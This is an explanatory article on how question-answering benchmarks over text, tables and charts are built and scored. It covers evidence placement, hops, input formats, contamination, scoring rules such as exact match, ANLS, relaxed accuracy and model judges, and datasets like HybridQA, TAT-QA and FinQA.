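# Question answering over text, tables and charts: how benchmarks are built and what they test

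## What does a question over text, tables and charts ask a model to do?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure how well an AI model finds and uses information. In the simplest kind, the model reads a passage of prose. Company reports and official statistics usually spread their facts over sentences, tables and charts, and some benchmarks use such documents unaltered. Each form in which information appears (text, table, chart or picture) is called a modality, and a language model that accepts images as well as text is called multimodal.

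Each benchmark item contains a question, a context (the page or document that comes with the question) and a reference answer. Some items also mark the evidence for the answer. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu et al., 2026) contains 15,000 human-written questions about 5,859 PDF files, and for nearly all the questions, annotators recorded which pages and which tables, charts or passages support the answer. Researchers can use these marks to tell whether a model used the wrong page or misread the right one. To score the model's reply, a matching rule or a second model acting as judge compares it with the reference answer.

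### A worked example

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built *CT2C-QA*, a Chinese dataset, from official statistics pages. They illustrate the task with an easy question: what was the total profit of the mining industry in January–February 2024? The context is a web page with text, three tables and three charts. The answer, 188.10 billion yuan, is in the text and in a table, but not in any of the charts.

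The model must understand the question, pick the modality, find the value and then answer. The question here is about one amount, the profit (not the revenue) of one sector in one period. To pick the modality, the model must judge that the text and the tables bear on mining profits and that the charts do not. The value is in both the text and the first table of the official English version of the page, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *The Profit of Industrial Enterprises above Designated Size from January to February* (2024). One sentence gives the total profit of mining as 188.10 billion yuan, down 21.1 percent from a year earlier, and the table's mining row has 1881.0 in the profit column.

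A model can still get that last step wrong by copying "1881.0" from the right cell without its unit, because the English table counts in units of 100 million yuan. The Chinese text, which the news site Kankanews reprinted, doesn't have this problem, because its sentence and the table both give 1881.0 in the Chinese unit for 100 million.

The page also contains plausible wrong answers. The same table row gives mining's revenue (9022.8) and its costs (5883.5). A second table has a mining row too, but only with ratios such as profit per yuan of revenue. The third table has no mining row, but it lists profits for the sector's seven branches, from coal to "other ores", and these add up to 1881.0. A model could therefore reach the answer by reading a sentence, reading a cell or adding seven cells. The reference answer alone would not show which method it used.

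### Single-source, redundant and joint questions

How much a question tests depends on where its answer is. For example, on an invented page about a town's three library branches, the text states that the libraries received 90,000 visits last year and that only branches with at least five staff open on Sundays. A table lists visits and staff for each branch, with a total row. A line chart shows how many books each branch lent each month.

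- "How many staff work at the Harbour branch?" is a single-source question. Only the table has the number, though nothing in the question points to the table.
- "How many visits did the libraries receive last year?" has redundant evidence. The text gives the total and so does the table, and either is enough.
- "How many staff work at the branch that lent the most books in December?" is a joint question. The chart shows that the branch is Mill Road, and the table shows that Mill Road has five staff. The chart contains no staff numbers and the table no loans.

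A question that needs two tables, or two charts, is also joint, even though it involves only one modality.

The mining question is one of many that can be answered from more than one source. Zhao and colleagues report that 18.6% of questions can be answered from either text or a table, another 5.1% from text or a chart, and 4.2% from a table or a chart. A model that cannot read charts can still answer a question if the answer is also in the text, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that the model can use every modality on the page.

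It is hard to tell whether a question is truly joint. *WikiMixQA* (Foroutan, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions over Wikipedia tables and charts, and human annotators checked that each could only be answered by combining both of its sources. Marked evidence is a less reliable guide. Sourati and colleagues wrote 5,000 questions for pages with complex layouts, and 946 of them cite more than one type of evidence, but the researchers warn that this does not prove that every cited element is necessary. An annotator might mark both the sentence and the cell for mining profit even if either one alone would answer the question.

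### Hops and distractors

A hop is one step of finding or deriving a fact that the next step needs. The December question takes two hops, because the model must find the branch and then how many staff it has. "Does the branch that lent the most books in December open on Sundays?" takes three, because the model must then apply the rule in the text to Mill Road's five staff. The number of hops is separate from the number of modalities, since a chain of three look-ups can stay inside one table.

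Errors tend to build up along a chain. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six recent models 41 questions about an artificial archive of text-only financial documents. With only the relevant documents present, every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly. On five-hop questions, accuracy ranged from 55% to about 86%. There were only seven five-hop questions, each run three times. The hop counts are those the designers intended, and a model may find a shorter route.

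Sánchez then added the rest of the archive, and overall accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points. Irrelevant material like this is called a distractor. A wrong option in a multiple-choice test is also a distractor if it is plausible enough that a model with a partial understanding of the evidence might choose it. *FCMR* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024), a benchmark on company finances, creates false statements by replacing the company in a true statement with another from the same item. The companies and quantities in the false statement all appear in the context, so the model has to check the facts to reject it.

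### How the evidence reaches the model

A model receives the mining page in whatever form the benchmark's designers chose, and each form leaves out some of what a person sees in the original layout.

Prose is the easiest of the three for a model to process. Software splits it into tokens (words or parts of words), which the model processes in order. Zhao and colleagues converted each web page into lightly formatted text and put a label such as "table1" or "img1" where each table or chart had appeared. The labels preserve the order of the page, but a model that receives only this text has no information about what a chart shows.

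Tables have two dimensions, so turning one into text means writing out its cells in a line. HTML, the code behind web pages, can record merged cells and several levels of heading, but it uses many extra tokens. Markdown and CSV separate cells with simple marks, and *RealHiTBench* (2025) warns that such formats are unlikely to carry a complex structure. JSON, which Kim and colleagues use, attaches a name to each value. Zhao and colleagues write tables as tuples, which are plain lists of values, and leave out the elements that mark hierarchy. In the mining table, for example, the top row of headings is revenue, costs and profits, and each has the same two headings beneath it, volume and growth rate. Without the top row, three columns would all be called "volume".

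The choice of text format for a table usually matters little. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that the gap between Markdown and HTML was typically 1–2%. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tables from telecommunications standards, where nested headings are common. HTML did best for most models, while Markdown used 42% fewer tokens at competitive accuracy. In *LTEM* (2026), however, the ranking of the formats changed from one test set to another.

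A table can also be given to the model as an image, which keeps the layout but can make the digits hard to read. The model converts the image into visual tokens. In the Qwen models that Alonso and Lapata (2026) tested for *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image 1,024 pixels wide and 640 high takes 32 × 20 = 640 tokens. On short financial documents, two of the models they tested were as accurate with large enough images as with HTML, and used fewer input tokens. With smaller images, cell values became illegible and accuracy fell, but even at 64 tokens per table the models could still tell which tables a question needed. Shrinking therefore impairs finding the value, the third step of the mining example, well before it impairs choosing the source. Ezzakri and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy with an older model, which scored 85.6% with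 HTML and 77.2% with images of the same tables. *RealHiTBench* reports that images work even less well for very large tables, because they either cut off part of the data or blur it.

A multimodal model can read a chart directly from the image. Otherwise, the model or a separate program first performs chart-to-table conversion, which means estimating the values behind the bars or lines and writing them out as a table. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate this conversion is. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, got the rows and columns right for 97% of 200 charts. On 50 other charts, each drawn with and without printed values, the model's full tables were off by an average of 1.3% when the values were printed and 7.2% when it had to estimate them from the axis. An error of 7% often doesn't change which bar is tallest,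 but it makes the calculated difference between two bars of similar height unreliable.

Converting a chart to a table also discards everything except numbers and labels. *DePlot* (2022), an early and much-used converter, ignores colour and orientation, so its tables don't show which values belong to "the red line". *InterChart* (2025) found that tables often lowered accuracy on complex real-world charts. But on Kim and colleagues' hardest questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 24% with chart images to 33% with *DePlot* tables. Whether conversion helps seems to depend on how badly the model reads the chart image.

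On simple charts, that weakness has largely disappeared. In a quiz by Sánchez, five of six current models read every value correctly from images of charts and tables, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read 68% correctly. Using what a chart shows is a separate skill. *Format Matters* (2025) tested 12 multimodal models on checking scientific claims and found that they did better with tables than with charts as evidence. In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models the same data as tables and as charts and examined their internals, which are public. For one model, a simple classifier trained on its internal activations judged 82.7% of claims correctly from bar charts, while the model's own replies were right 56.2% of the time, so the model had encoded information that its replies did not use. Nobody has shown the same for the largest commercial models, whose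 internals outsiders cannot inspect.

### Contamination and the three test settings

A model can answer correctly without using the context. The mining figure has been on the web since 2024, in two languages and on news sites, so it may be in a model's training data. Researchers call it contamination when the training data includes the facts or the test questions themselves, so that the model can answer from memory.

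Ezzakri and colleagues trained a small model further on telecommunications documents and tables, including some of the tables in their test but none of the test questions. Its accuracy when answering without seeing the tables rose from 26% to 50%.

Kim and colleagues suspected the same in MultiModalQA, a 2021 dataset built from Wikipedia. They withheld the pictures from questions meant to require text, a table and a picture together. GPT-4o still answered 43% exactly right, compared with 63% with the pictures. It most likely remembered the answers, though the remaining text and table may also have helped it guess some of them. When they withheld the charts from their own hardest questions, the model scored 15%, close to the 12% expected from random choice.

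Benchmark designers vary what they give the model so they can measure memory, reading and searching separately. Foroutan and colleagues use three settings, and Sourati and colleagues have a close counterpart of each. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Setting | What the model receives | GPT-4o, Foroutan and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, Sourati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
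| Blind | The question alone | 33.5 | 21.4 |
| Oracle | The evidence the question needs | 71.4 | 81.7 |
| Whole-page | The full page or document | 55.2 | 79.1 |

A blind score well above chance suggests contamination or questions that are easy to guess. Chance is 25% in the four-option test of Foroutan and colleagues, so GPT-4o's 33.5% suggests at most a small amount of either. The oracle score shows how well a model reads and reasons when it doesn't have to search for the evidence, and the drop from oracle to whole-page shows how much having to search lowers the score.

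That drop was 16 points for GPT-4o and under 3 for Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, but the evidence is not equally hard to find in the two tests. About a third of the questions in Sourati and colleagues' test concern a chart on a single-page document. For these, the oracle and whole-page settings supply the same page, so the model has nothing to search for. The oracle setting also supplies complete supporting pages, so even in that setting the model must locate the right table or paragraph.

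## How is an answer marked right or wrong?

A scoring rule marks each reply by comparing it with the reference answer, and a model's accuracy on a benchmark is the average of these marks. For the mining question, "188.10 billion yuan", "CNY 188.1bn" and "1881.0, in units of 100 million yuan" are all correct. "188.10 million yuan" is wrong, although it differs from the reference by a single letter. A rule can reject a correct reply or accept a wrong one, and loosening it to avoid the first error usually makes the second more common.

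### Exact match

Exact match gives 1 if the reply and the reference are the same string and 0 otherwise. Most versions first convert both strings to lowercase and remove punctuation, so "Manufacturing." matches "manufacturing". "The total profit was 188.10 billion yuan" still scores 0 against "188.10 billion yuan".

Exact match suited older systems that copied a few words out of a passage. Chat models tend to write sentences, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that exact match is fit for marking them. *MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how many correct replies matching can miss. The benchmark has 8,960 versions of 128 chart and table questions, in 24 languages. Direct matching marked 3,925 replies from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (44%) as correct. The same model then judged whether the remaining replies matched the reference in meaning, which raised accuracy to 81.9%. If those judgements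 were right, direct matching alone would have marked nearly half of the correct replies wrong.

Exact match is still used alongside looser rules. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports both exact match and a looser score for document and chart questions. Some benchmarks of questions about photographs also use exact match, but they compare the reply with answers collected from several people. The mark is min(N/3, 1), where N is the number of people whose answer the reply matches, so a reply that matches two people's answers earns 0.67.

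### Partial credit for words and characters

Token F1 gives credit for shared words. Precision, P, is the fraction of the reply's words that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the reply. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "188.10 billion yuan". The reply "about 188.10 billion yuan in total" has six words, including all three in the reference, so its precision is 3/6, its recall is 3/3 and its F1 is 0.67. The wrong reply "288.10 billion yuan" matches two of the three reference words, so its precision and recall are both 2/3 and its F1 is also 0.67. Token F1 counts the number as one word among several, even when the question asks for that number.

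DROP, a 2019 reading benchmark, introduced a number-aware version that corrects this by setting the score to 0 when the numbers disagree. TAT-QA, a 2021 dataset of questions about company reports, has a stricter form, in which the reply's number, multiplied by its scale (thousand, million and so on), must equal the reference value exactly. Under this rule, "288.10 billion yuan" and "188.10 million yuan" both drop to 0, while the padded correct reply keeps its 0.67. But a sensibly rounded reply, "188 billion yuan", also scores 0.

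ANLS, or average normalised Levenshtein similarity, gives credit for shared characters. It makes allowance for software that misreads a letter or two in an image. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a normalised distance, NL. In the form that Vu, Duong and colleagues (2025) set out in *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images*, the mark for one question is:

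- 1 − NL, if NL is below 0.5
- 0, if NL is 0.5 or more

If the reference is "manufacturing" and the reply is "manufacturng", one letter is missing, so the edit distance is 1. The longer string has 13 characters, so the mark is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92. If a question has several reference answers, the reply is marked against the closest one. The benchmark score is the average mark over all questions.

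The cut-off stops unrelated strings from earning credit for sharing a few letters. It also marks correct answers wrong when they are much longer than the reference. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (2025), which tests whether models can read checkboxes on forms, uses ANLS*, a variant that can handle lists, and its prompt forbids full sentences.

Spelling is a poor guide to meaning, though. "Decrease" differs from "increase" by two substitutions in eight characters, so it scores 0.75 when the correct answer is "increase". "18.6%" scores 0.8 when the correct answer is "8.6%", and "fell" scores 0 when it is "decline". A higher threshold removes some of these errors. In *ChartGalaxy++* (2026), a dataset of infographic charts, a text reply that does not contain the reference answer must score at least 0.8 on a related measure. This measure is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total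 number of characters in both strings. "Decrease" shares the six letters "crease" with "increase", so it scores 12/16, or 0.75, and is marked wrong.

### CT2C-QA's Keyword Match

Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with their own rule, Keyword Match, which extracts the keywords from the reference answer and scores the reply 1 if it contains them, ignoring capitalization and extra symbols. In their example, the keywords are "38,336.9" and "8.6%". The rule drops the comma and the percent sign, finds "38336.9" and "8.6" in the model's reply, and counts the reply as correct, whereas exact match would have rejected it for its wording.

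The weakness is that a reply can contain the right characters without giving the right answer. Suppose 38,336.9 is an amount in units of 100 million yuan and 8.6% is its growth over a year. The replies below are invented and marked according to the rule's published description.

| Invented reply | Keyword Match | Is the reply correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "It was 38336.9, up 8.6 percent." | 1 | Yes |
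| "The page gives 35,210.4, 38,336.9, 41,077.2, 5.1%, 8.6% and 9.9%." | 1 | No, it doesn't choose |
| "It was 38,336.9, up 18.6%." | 1 | No |
| "It was 38,336.9, down 8.6%." | 1 | No |
| "It was 3,833.69 billion yuan, up 8.6%." | 0 | Yes |

The reply with 18.6% passes because the characters "8.6" occur inside "18.6". The list passes because the rule has no penalty for extra numbers. A model that writes out its working can easily pass in the same way, by printing the right figure before reaching a wrong conclusion. In this dataset, 50.5% of the reference answers contain a number.

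Zhao and colleagues describe no safeguard against either error. They promise to release their code later, and it may be stricter than the description. Two small changes would prevent most of these errors: requiring that no other digit touch the matched number, and marking only the model's final answer. The checker in *ChartGalaxy++* still accepts a text reply that contains the reference answer, but it compares numbers by value, so it does not accept 18.6 for 8.6. When the prompt asks for working, it checks only the final-answer field.

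The cross-language version of Keyword Match addresses another kind of false rejection. Many of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested had learned mostly from English text and sometimes answered Chinese questions in English. The ordinary rule would reject "manufacturing" because it doesn't contain the Chinese characters for the word. The cross-language rule accepts the essential information in either language, though the paper doesn't explain how it matches the two. The change raised the overall score of the researchers' own system by only 0.4 points, but it raised models' scores by up to 5.3 points in a test on single charts.

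### Tolerance on numbers

Someone who estimates a bar's height from the axis will rarely hit the exact value. Relaxed accuracy therefore accepts a number if

|reply − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.05

and, in its original form, demands an exact match for text. If the reference is 8.6, any reply from 8.17 to 9.03 is correct and 18.6 is wrong.

The 5% allowance makes sense only for values that the reader has to estimate. The mining table prints 1881.0, but a model that misreads it as 1811.0 is off by only 3.7% and still gets full marks. On a page that mixes text, tables and charts, the same allowance applies to a figure in a sentence and to the height of an unlabelled bar. When a question has redundant evidence, the rule can't distinguish a model that miscopied the figure from one that estimated it well.

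Reading error depends on the scale of the axis, so a percentage of the reference value is also an odd way to measure it. One of the reference answers in CT2C-QA is a growth rate of 0.1%. The rule accepts 0.095% to 0.105%, but nobody could read an unlabelled chart that precisely if its axis ran from −10% to 10%. If a price index stands at 102 on an axis from 98 to 104, the accepted range is 96.9 to 107.1, so any value on the axis would be marked correct. The formula is undefined when the reference value is zero.

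The problem with a 5% tolerance is clearest when the answer is a year. As Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChartM3*, if the reference answer is 2000, anything from 1900 to 2100 is accepted. If the question is in which year exports peaked, and the chart covers 1990 to 2020, any year on the chart will be marked right. A smaller tolerance helps little, since 2% still accepts 1960 to 2040 and even 0.1% accepts 1998 to 2002.

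Units cause the opposite error. Xu and colleagues give the examples of "5" against "5 meters" and "5" against "5 million", where one string omits the unit. A simple program cannot read "5 meters" as a number, so it compares the two as text and finds a mismatch. Converting the strings to bare numbers isn't enough, because "188.10 billion" and "1881.0 hundred million" are the same amount, but 188.10 is 90% below 1881.0.

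*ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder successor to the chart benchmark ChartQA, corrects the scoring of years by requiring an exact match. It also requires an exact match for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, keeps the 5% margin for other numbers and uses ANLS for text. The scoring program must still distinguish the year "2010" from, say, a count of 2010 factories. Scores for text answers still have the faults of ANLS, including the partial credit for "decrease".

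Researchers have also applied the repaired rule in different ways. As Vu and colleagues write the rule, a list's mark is the share of its items that are correct. *SketchVL* (2026) marks *ChartQAPro* replies with a language model, which is instructed to accept a list only if every item is correct. A reply with two of three items right therefore scores 0.67 under the first version and 0 under the second, though both studies call their metric "relaxed".

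The width of the margin is also open to dispute. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, built a benchmark of 2,453 questions about charts with no printed values. In their study, people's estimates of such values consistently fell within 2%, so they set the tolerance there. This is a better basis than custom, and it makes the test stricter. For a reference answer of 50, the accepted range shrinks from 47.5–52.5 to 49–51.

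However, their own results make 2% look too strict for some charts. People scored 78.6% on the benchmark, and only 52% on real-world charts that combine bars with lines. Some of those errors may come from reading the wrong bar or line, but so many errors suggest that people can't consistently estimate values to within 2%. A single margin probably can't suit every chart. *ChartGalaxy++* has two, 5% for some numerical questions and 0.1% for others, which at least lets a benchmark treat estimated and exact values differently.

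### A language model as judge

A language model can recognise that "fell" means "declined", while rules that compare strings cannot. Usually, the judge model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply correct or incorrect. The benchmark score is the share of replies marked correct. If the reference is "decline" and the reply is "Imports fell compared with October", a competent judge marks it correct, while exact match and ANLS both give 0.

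When a language model judges the replies, the rule for marking them depends on its prompt. Vu and colleagues tell the judge to accept synonyms but to require exact matches for numbers. *SketchVL* tells the judge to convert units where necessary, calculate the relative error and accept errors of up to 5%. If the reference answer is 8.6, a reply of 8.4 is wrong under the first prompt but right under the second.

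Relying on a language model to check a numerical tolerance is also risky. Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *ChartAgent*, found that model judges may apply the 5% limit inconsistently or overlook small deviations. They therefore use GPT-4o only to rewrite the reply and the reference in a common format, removing units and converting scales, and then use ordinary code to check whether the numbers are within 5%. If the answer isn't a number, the rewritten strings must match exactly. This avoids the model's arithmetic errors, but the code doesn't catch mistakes in GPT-4o's conversion.

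Jiang and colleagues use a program to accept direct matches and send only the remaining answers to a judge model. They then marked the same replies with different judges, using the same prompt. Four tested models scored 0.95 to 1.48 points higher in accuracy with OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 as judge than with GPT-6 Astra, and 0.03 to 2.41 points lower with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba. All three judges ranked the four models in the same order.

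That order is reliable only when the same judge marks every model. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats GPT-5.6 Sol under each of the three judges, but Gemini scores 78.8% under Qwen3.8-27B, while Sol scores 79.8% under GPT-5.5. A reader who took one figure from each of two studies that used different judges could wrongly rank Sol above Gemini. Jiang and colleagues add that only independent human marking could show which judge is the most accurate.

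GPT-6 Astra does not appear to favour its own replies when it acts as the judge. Replacing it with the Qwen judge lowered Astra's accuracy by 0.03 points, a smaller drop than for any other model. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

Judges do much worse when they have no reference answer. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) asked three multimodal models to grade replies from 1 to 5, given only the image, the question and the reply. On 5,717 replies in 14 kinds of visual task, the models' grades matched a human annotator's 32% to 34% of the time and were off by two points or more 24% to 30% of the time. All three models graded the worst replies too high, by 0.9 to 2 points on average, and the best replies too low.

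For one judge, Kumar and colleagues calculated how wide a range of grades must be to include the human grade 90% of the time. On ChartQA questions, the range was 3.1 points on a scale that spans only 4. Yet the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones was 0.51, the highest of the 14 tasks. The judge's grades partly separated better replies from worse ones, but each grade on its own carried little information. Even the ranking was far from reliable, since across all tasks the three judges' correlations with human grades were between 0.30 and 0.46.

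Part of the disagreement may come from the human grades, since only one person graded each of the 5,717 replies. On a set of image captions that several people had graded, the same judge matched the human grade 81% of the time and needed a range of only 0.7 points. But captions may also be easier to grade, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

This evidence mostly shows what benchmarks with known answers should avoid. Comparing a short reply with a reference answer is much easier than grading it from a chart, and the three judges, one of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old by the standards of late 2026. But if the reference answer is wrong and the judge sees only text, it will fail every model that read the chart correctly.

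### How far scores move when the rule changes

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the scoring rule while testing whether their training data improved models' chart reading. They marked answers to ChartQA questions with the original relaxed accuracy, with a version that removes units and standardises numbers ("116,000" becomes "116000"), and with Alibaba's Qwen-Max as judge. The table gives the change in accuracy after training, in percentage points. Fine-tuning here means training on worked examples, and reinforcement learning means rewarding the model for correct final answers.

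| Model and training | Original rule | Units and formats cleaned | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B, fine-tuned on 142,000 examples | −8.7 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned on 142,000 examples | −5.0 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned on 30,000 examples | −3.5 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reinforcement learning on 30,000 examples | −3.6 | +1.7 | +1.4 |

Training lowered every model's score under the original rule, but raised scores in three cases out of four under either of the other two. For example, LLaVA-OV-7B fell from 80.72% to 72.04% after training under the original rule, but rose from 81.08% to 82.00% under the rule that cleans up units and formats. Cleaning changes only how a number is written, so most of the apparent damage must come from the way the trained models wrote their answers.

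Before training, the three rules had given scores within one point of each other on both models. A rule can seem harmless for years and then fail when a new model writes its answers in a different style. This matters for any comparison between an old system that gives only numbers and a recent one that includes explanations.

Small score differences can change sign depending on which model judges the answers. On CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers, the model fine-tuned on 30,000 examples lost 0.4 points when GPT-4o judged the answers and gained 0.1 when Qwen-Max did. For their own benchmark, Xu and colleagues adjusted the judge's prompt and discarded questions that produced inconsistent verdicts. This makes the scores more stable but may also remove questions whose answers are hard to put in a standard form.

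### Multiple choice or free answers

A multiple-choice test avoids nearly all of these difficulties. The reply is a letter, a program checks whether it is the right one, and accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Units, synonyms and rounding don't matter, and two laboratories will mark the same replies identically.

A model can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. With k options, a model that picks at random scores 1/k on average, which is 25% for four options. If a model can answer a fraction p of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is p + (1 − p)/k. A model that can answer 40% of the questions on a four-option test would therefore be expected to score 55%. This formula can overestimate how many questions a model can answer, because a model that rules out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other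 two. Designers can lower the chance level by asking for several judgements at once. FCMR, for example, gives credit only if a model judges all three statements in an item correctly.

Options can also make a question easier in ways that chance levels don't capture. If the choices for a bar's height are 100, 200, 300 and 400, a model can misread the bar by 10% and still pick the right option, because it is still the nearest. More seriously, options can let a model skip one of the sources a question was meant to combine. The library question asked how many staff work at the branch that lent the most books in December, which requires both the chart and the table when no options are given. If the options are 5, 14, 23 and 40, and only one of these numbers appears in the table, a model can answer without looking at the chart.

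Defenders of multiple choice can blame these faults on badly chosen options. If each wrong option is the staff number of another branch, a model can no longer pick out the answer from the table alone. A blind test then shows how much guessing remains. Both precautions take work, and a blind test doesn't show whether a model could answer from only one of the two sources. Checking that requires another test with each source removed in turn.

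*ChartQAPro* contains both multiple-choice and short factual questions. GPT-4o scored 47% on multiple choice and 36% on short factual questions when answering directly, and 62% and 37% when reasoning step by step. People scored 94% and 80%. The two sets contain different questions, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of format, but they are a good reason to report a separate score for each kind, even if an average is also given.

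The argument for free answers has become stronger as judges have improved. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, replacing the judge changed a model's score by at most 2.4 points, whereas guessing among four options gives a model with no knowledge about 25 points. However, repeated checks can measure the effect of chance precisely, while nobody yet knows how often a given judge is wrong on a new dataset. For short answers with a clear reference, free answers with an arithmetic check on numbers now seem the better choice. Multiple choice still makes sense for long answers that could be worded in many ways.

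The table lists typical failures of each rule. Decimal scores are partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Suitable use | Wrong replies that gain credit | Correct replies that lose credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Years, names, closed choices | Lucky guesses | The right value in a full sentence |
| Token F1 | Short phrases | "288.10 billion yuan" for "188.10 billion yuan" (0.67) | Padded replies |
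| Number-aware F1 | Financial questions | The right number with the wrong direction, such as "down 8.6%" for "up 8.6%" | Rounded numbers |
| ANLS | Words read from images | "Decrease" for "increase" (0.75) | "Fell" for "decline" |
| Keyword Match | Long replies | 18.6% for 8.6%; lists of numbers | The same amount in another unit |
| Relaxed accuracy, 5% | Values estimated from a chart | 1900 for 2000; misread table cells | "5 meters" for "5"; estimates of values near zero |
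| *ChartQAPro* rule | Mixed questions about charts | Misread printed values within 5% | Synonyms |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Answers with many possible wordings | Guesses, 25% of the time with four options | Replies that give the value but no letter |
| Language model as judge | Free answers with a clear reference | Numbers just outside the tolerance | Any reply that is right where the reference is wrong |

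## What did datasets with two kinds of evidence test?

A scoring rule can't show whether a question requires the evidence it was meant to require. That depends on how the question is written, and the datasets that paired tables with prose between 2020 and 2022 show how hard it is to write questions that do. Over the same years, other researchers built datasets of questions about single charts, which tested a different skill, reading values that weren't printed on the chart.

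### Wikipedia tables with linked passages

*HybridQA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2020) started from 13,000 Wikipedia tables in which many cells link to other articles. Each question comes with one table and the opening of every linked article, up to 12 sentences each. The average table has about 16 rows and 44 links. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, wrote six questions per table, and five graduate students in computer science decided which batches to accept. Further filtering left 69,611 of about 78,000 questions.

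A typical question requires a model to find a table row and follow a link in it. For example, one table lists the athletes who carried Burma's flag at successive Olympics. To find out when the 2012 flag bearer was born, a model can look up the 2012 row, read the name Zaw Win Thet and search his linked article for a birth date. In the most common type, which makes up 35% of questions, the model finds an article that matches a clue in the question, goes back to the row that links to it, and follows another link in that row to the article containing the answer.

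Suppose the question asks instead when the *runner* who carried the flag in 2012 was born. Only one of the flag bearers was a runner, so a model can search the articles for a runner without using the table. Chen and colleagues call this a "fake" hybrid question and describe it as the most difficult bias to deal with. The graduate students rejected the ones they spotted, and a filter removed questions for which a simple word-matching search found the answer passage directly.

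To show that the remaining questions needed both sources, the researchers tested models that could use only one. A table-only model got 8.3% of the questions exactly right and a passage-only model 19.1%, while their best system using both reached 43.8% and people 88.2%. The low single-source scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a wrong answer may only mean that the model missed an answer that was there. A correct answer does suggest that one source was enough, unless the model made a lucky guess. The models were built around BERT, an early Google language model, and a better model might have answered many more questions from the passages alone.

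The combined system also shows how errors build up over several hops. It linked the question to candidate cells (87.4% success rate), picked one (87.9%), moved to the cell that held or linked to the answer (89.2%), and read the answer (61.9%). Multiplied together, these rates give 42%, close to the system's overall accuracy.

HybridQA gives the model the right table. In OTT-QA, the dataset introduced in *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2020), the model must search more than 400,000 tables and 5 million passages. Most of the questions came from HybridQA, and many made no sense without their table. For example, a question might mention "the players" when only the table's title showed that they were Dutch. Crowd workers therefore added the fewest words that made each question clear on its own, then rewrote the clumsiest quarter. Another 2,200 new questions,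 about tables that HybridQA had not used, brought the total to 45,841.

One OTT-QA question asks how many points per game LeBron James scored in the NBA season that COVID interrupted. The model has to identify that season and find a table of his career statistics.

Opening up the search to the rest of Wikipedia also changed what some questions tested, because a question that needs both a table and a passage on its own page may be answerable from facts repeated elsewhere. Of 100 questions the researchers examined, 13 needed only one table or one passage. They also found that this repetition made 9% answerable from one passage, 18% from two passages and 4% from two tables.

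Searching was the main difficulty at the time. The HybridQA system answered 9.7% of questions exactly right when it had to work from search results and 43.0% when it received the correct table and links. A new system that grouped table rows with related passages before searching reached 27.2%.

### Arithmetic over company reports

Only about 1% of HybridQA's answers require a calculation. MultiModalQA later added pictures to the text and tables from Wikipedia, but two other groups used company reports, where most questions of interest involve arithmetic.

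*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 2,757 tables from 182 financial reports, and each table comes with at least two paragraphs that describe or add to it. About 30 university students of finance or similar subjects wrote 16,552 questions, at least six per table, and recorded the calculation behind each computed answer. Two other people checked every item.

One question asks what share of Microsoft's total revenue in 2019 came from its commercial cloud business. The text gives cloud revenue as $38.1 billion and the table gives total revenue as 125,843, in millions. The model has to convert one of them before dividing:

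38,100 / 125,843 = 30.28%

*FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 8,281 questions about 2,789 pages from the earnings reports of large American companies. Eleven finance professionals, including accountants, wrote the questions because crowd workers had done the job badly in a trial. Each question comes with a program of up to five steps, built from ten operations such as "divide" and "table-average".

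A question about the satellite-navigation company Garmin asks how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, given the weighted average fair value of options. The text gives the total value of the vested shares (8,249 and 9,413) and the table gives the average value per option ($9.48 and $20.01). The program has three steps:

1. 9,413 / 20.01 ≈ 470
2. 8,249 / 9.48 ≈ 870
3. 470 − 870 = −400

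The programs make it possible to score a model's steps as well as its final number. Execution accuracy checks only the final number, so a model can be right by luck. Program accuracy checks whether the model's steps are mathematically equivalent to the reference steps, so it wrongly rejects valid alternative methods. In the original tests, the best system scored 61.2% on execution accuracy and 58.9% on program accuracy. Finance professionals scored 91.2% and 87.5%, and crowd workers scored about 50% on both.

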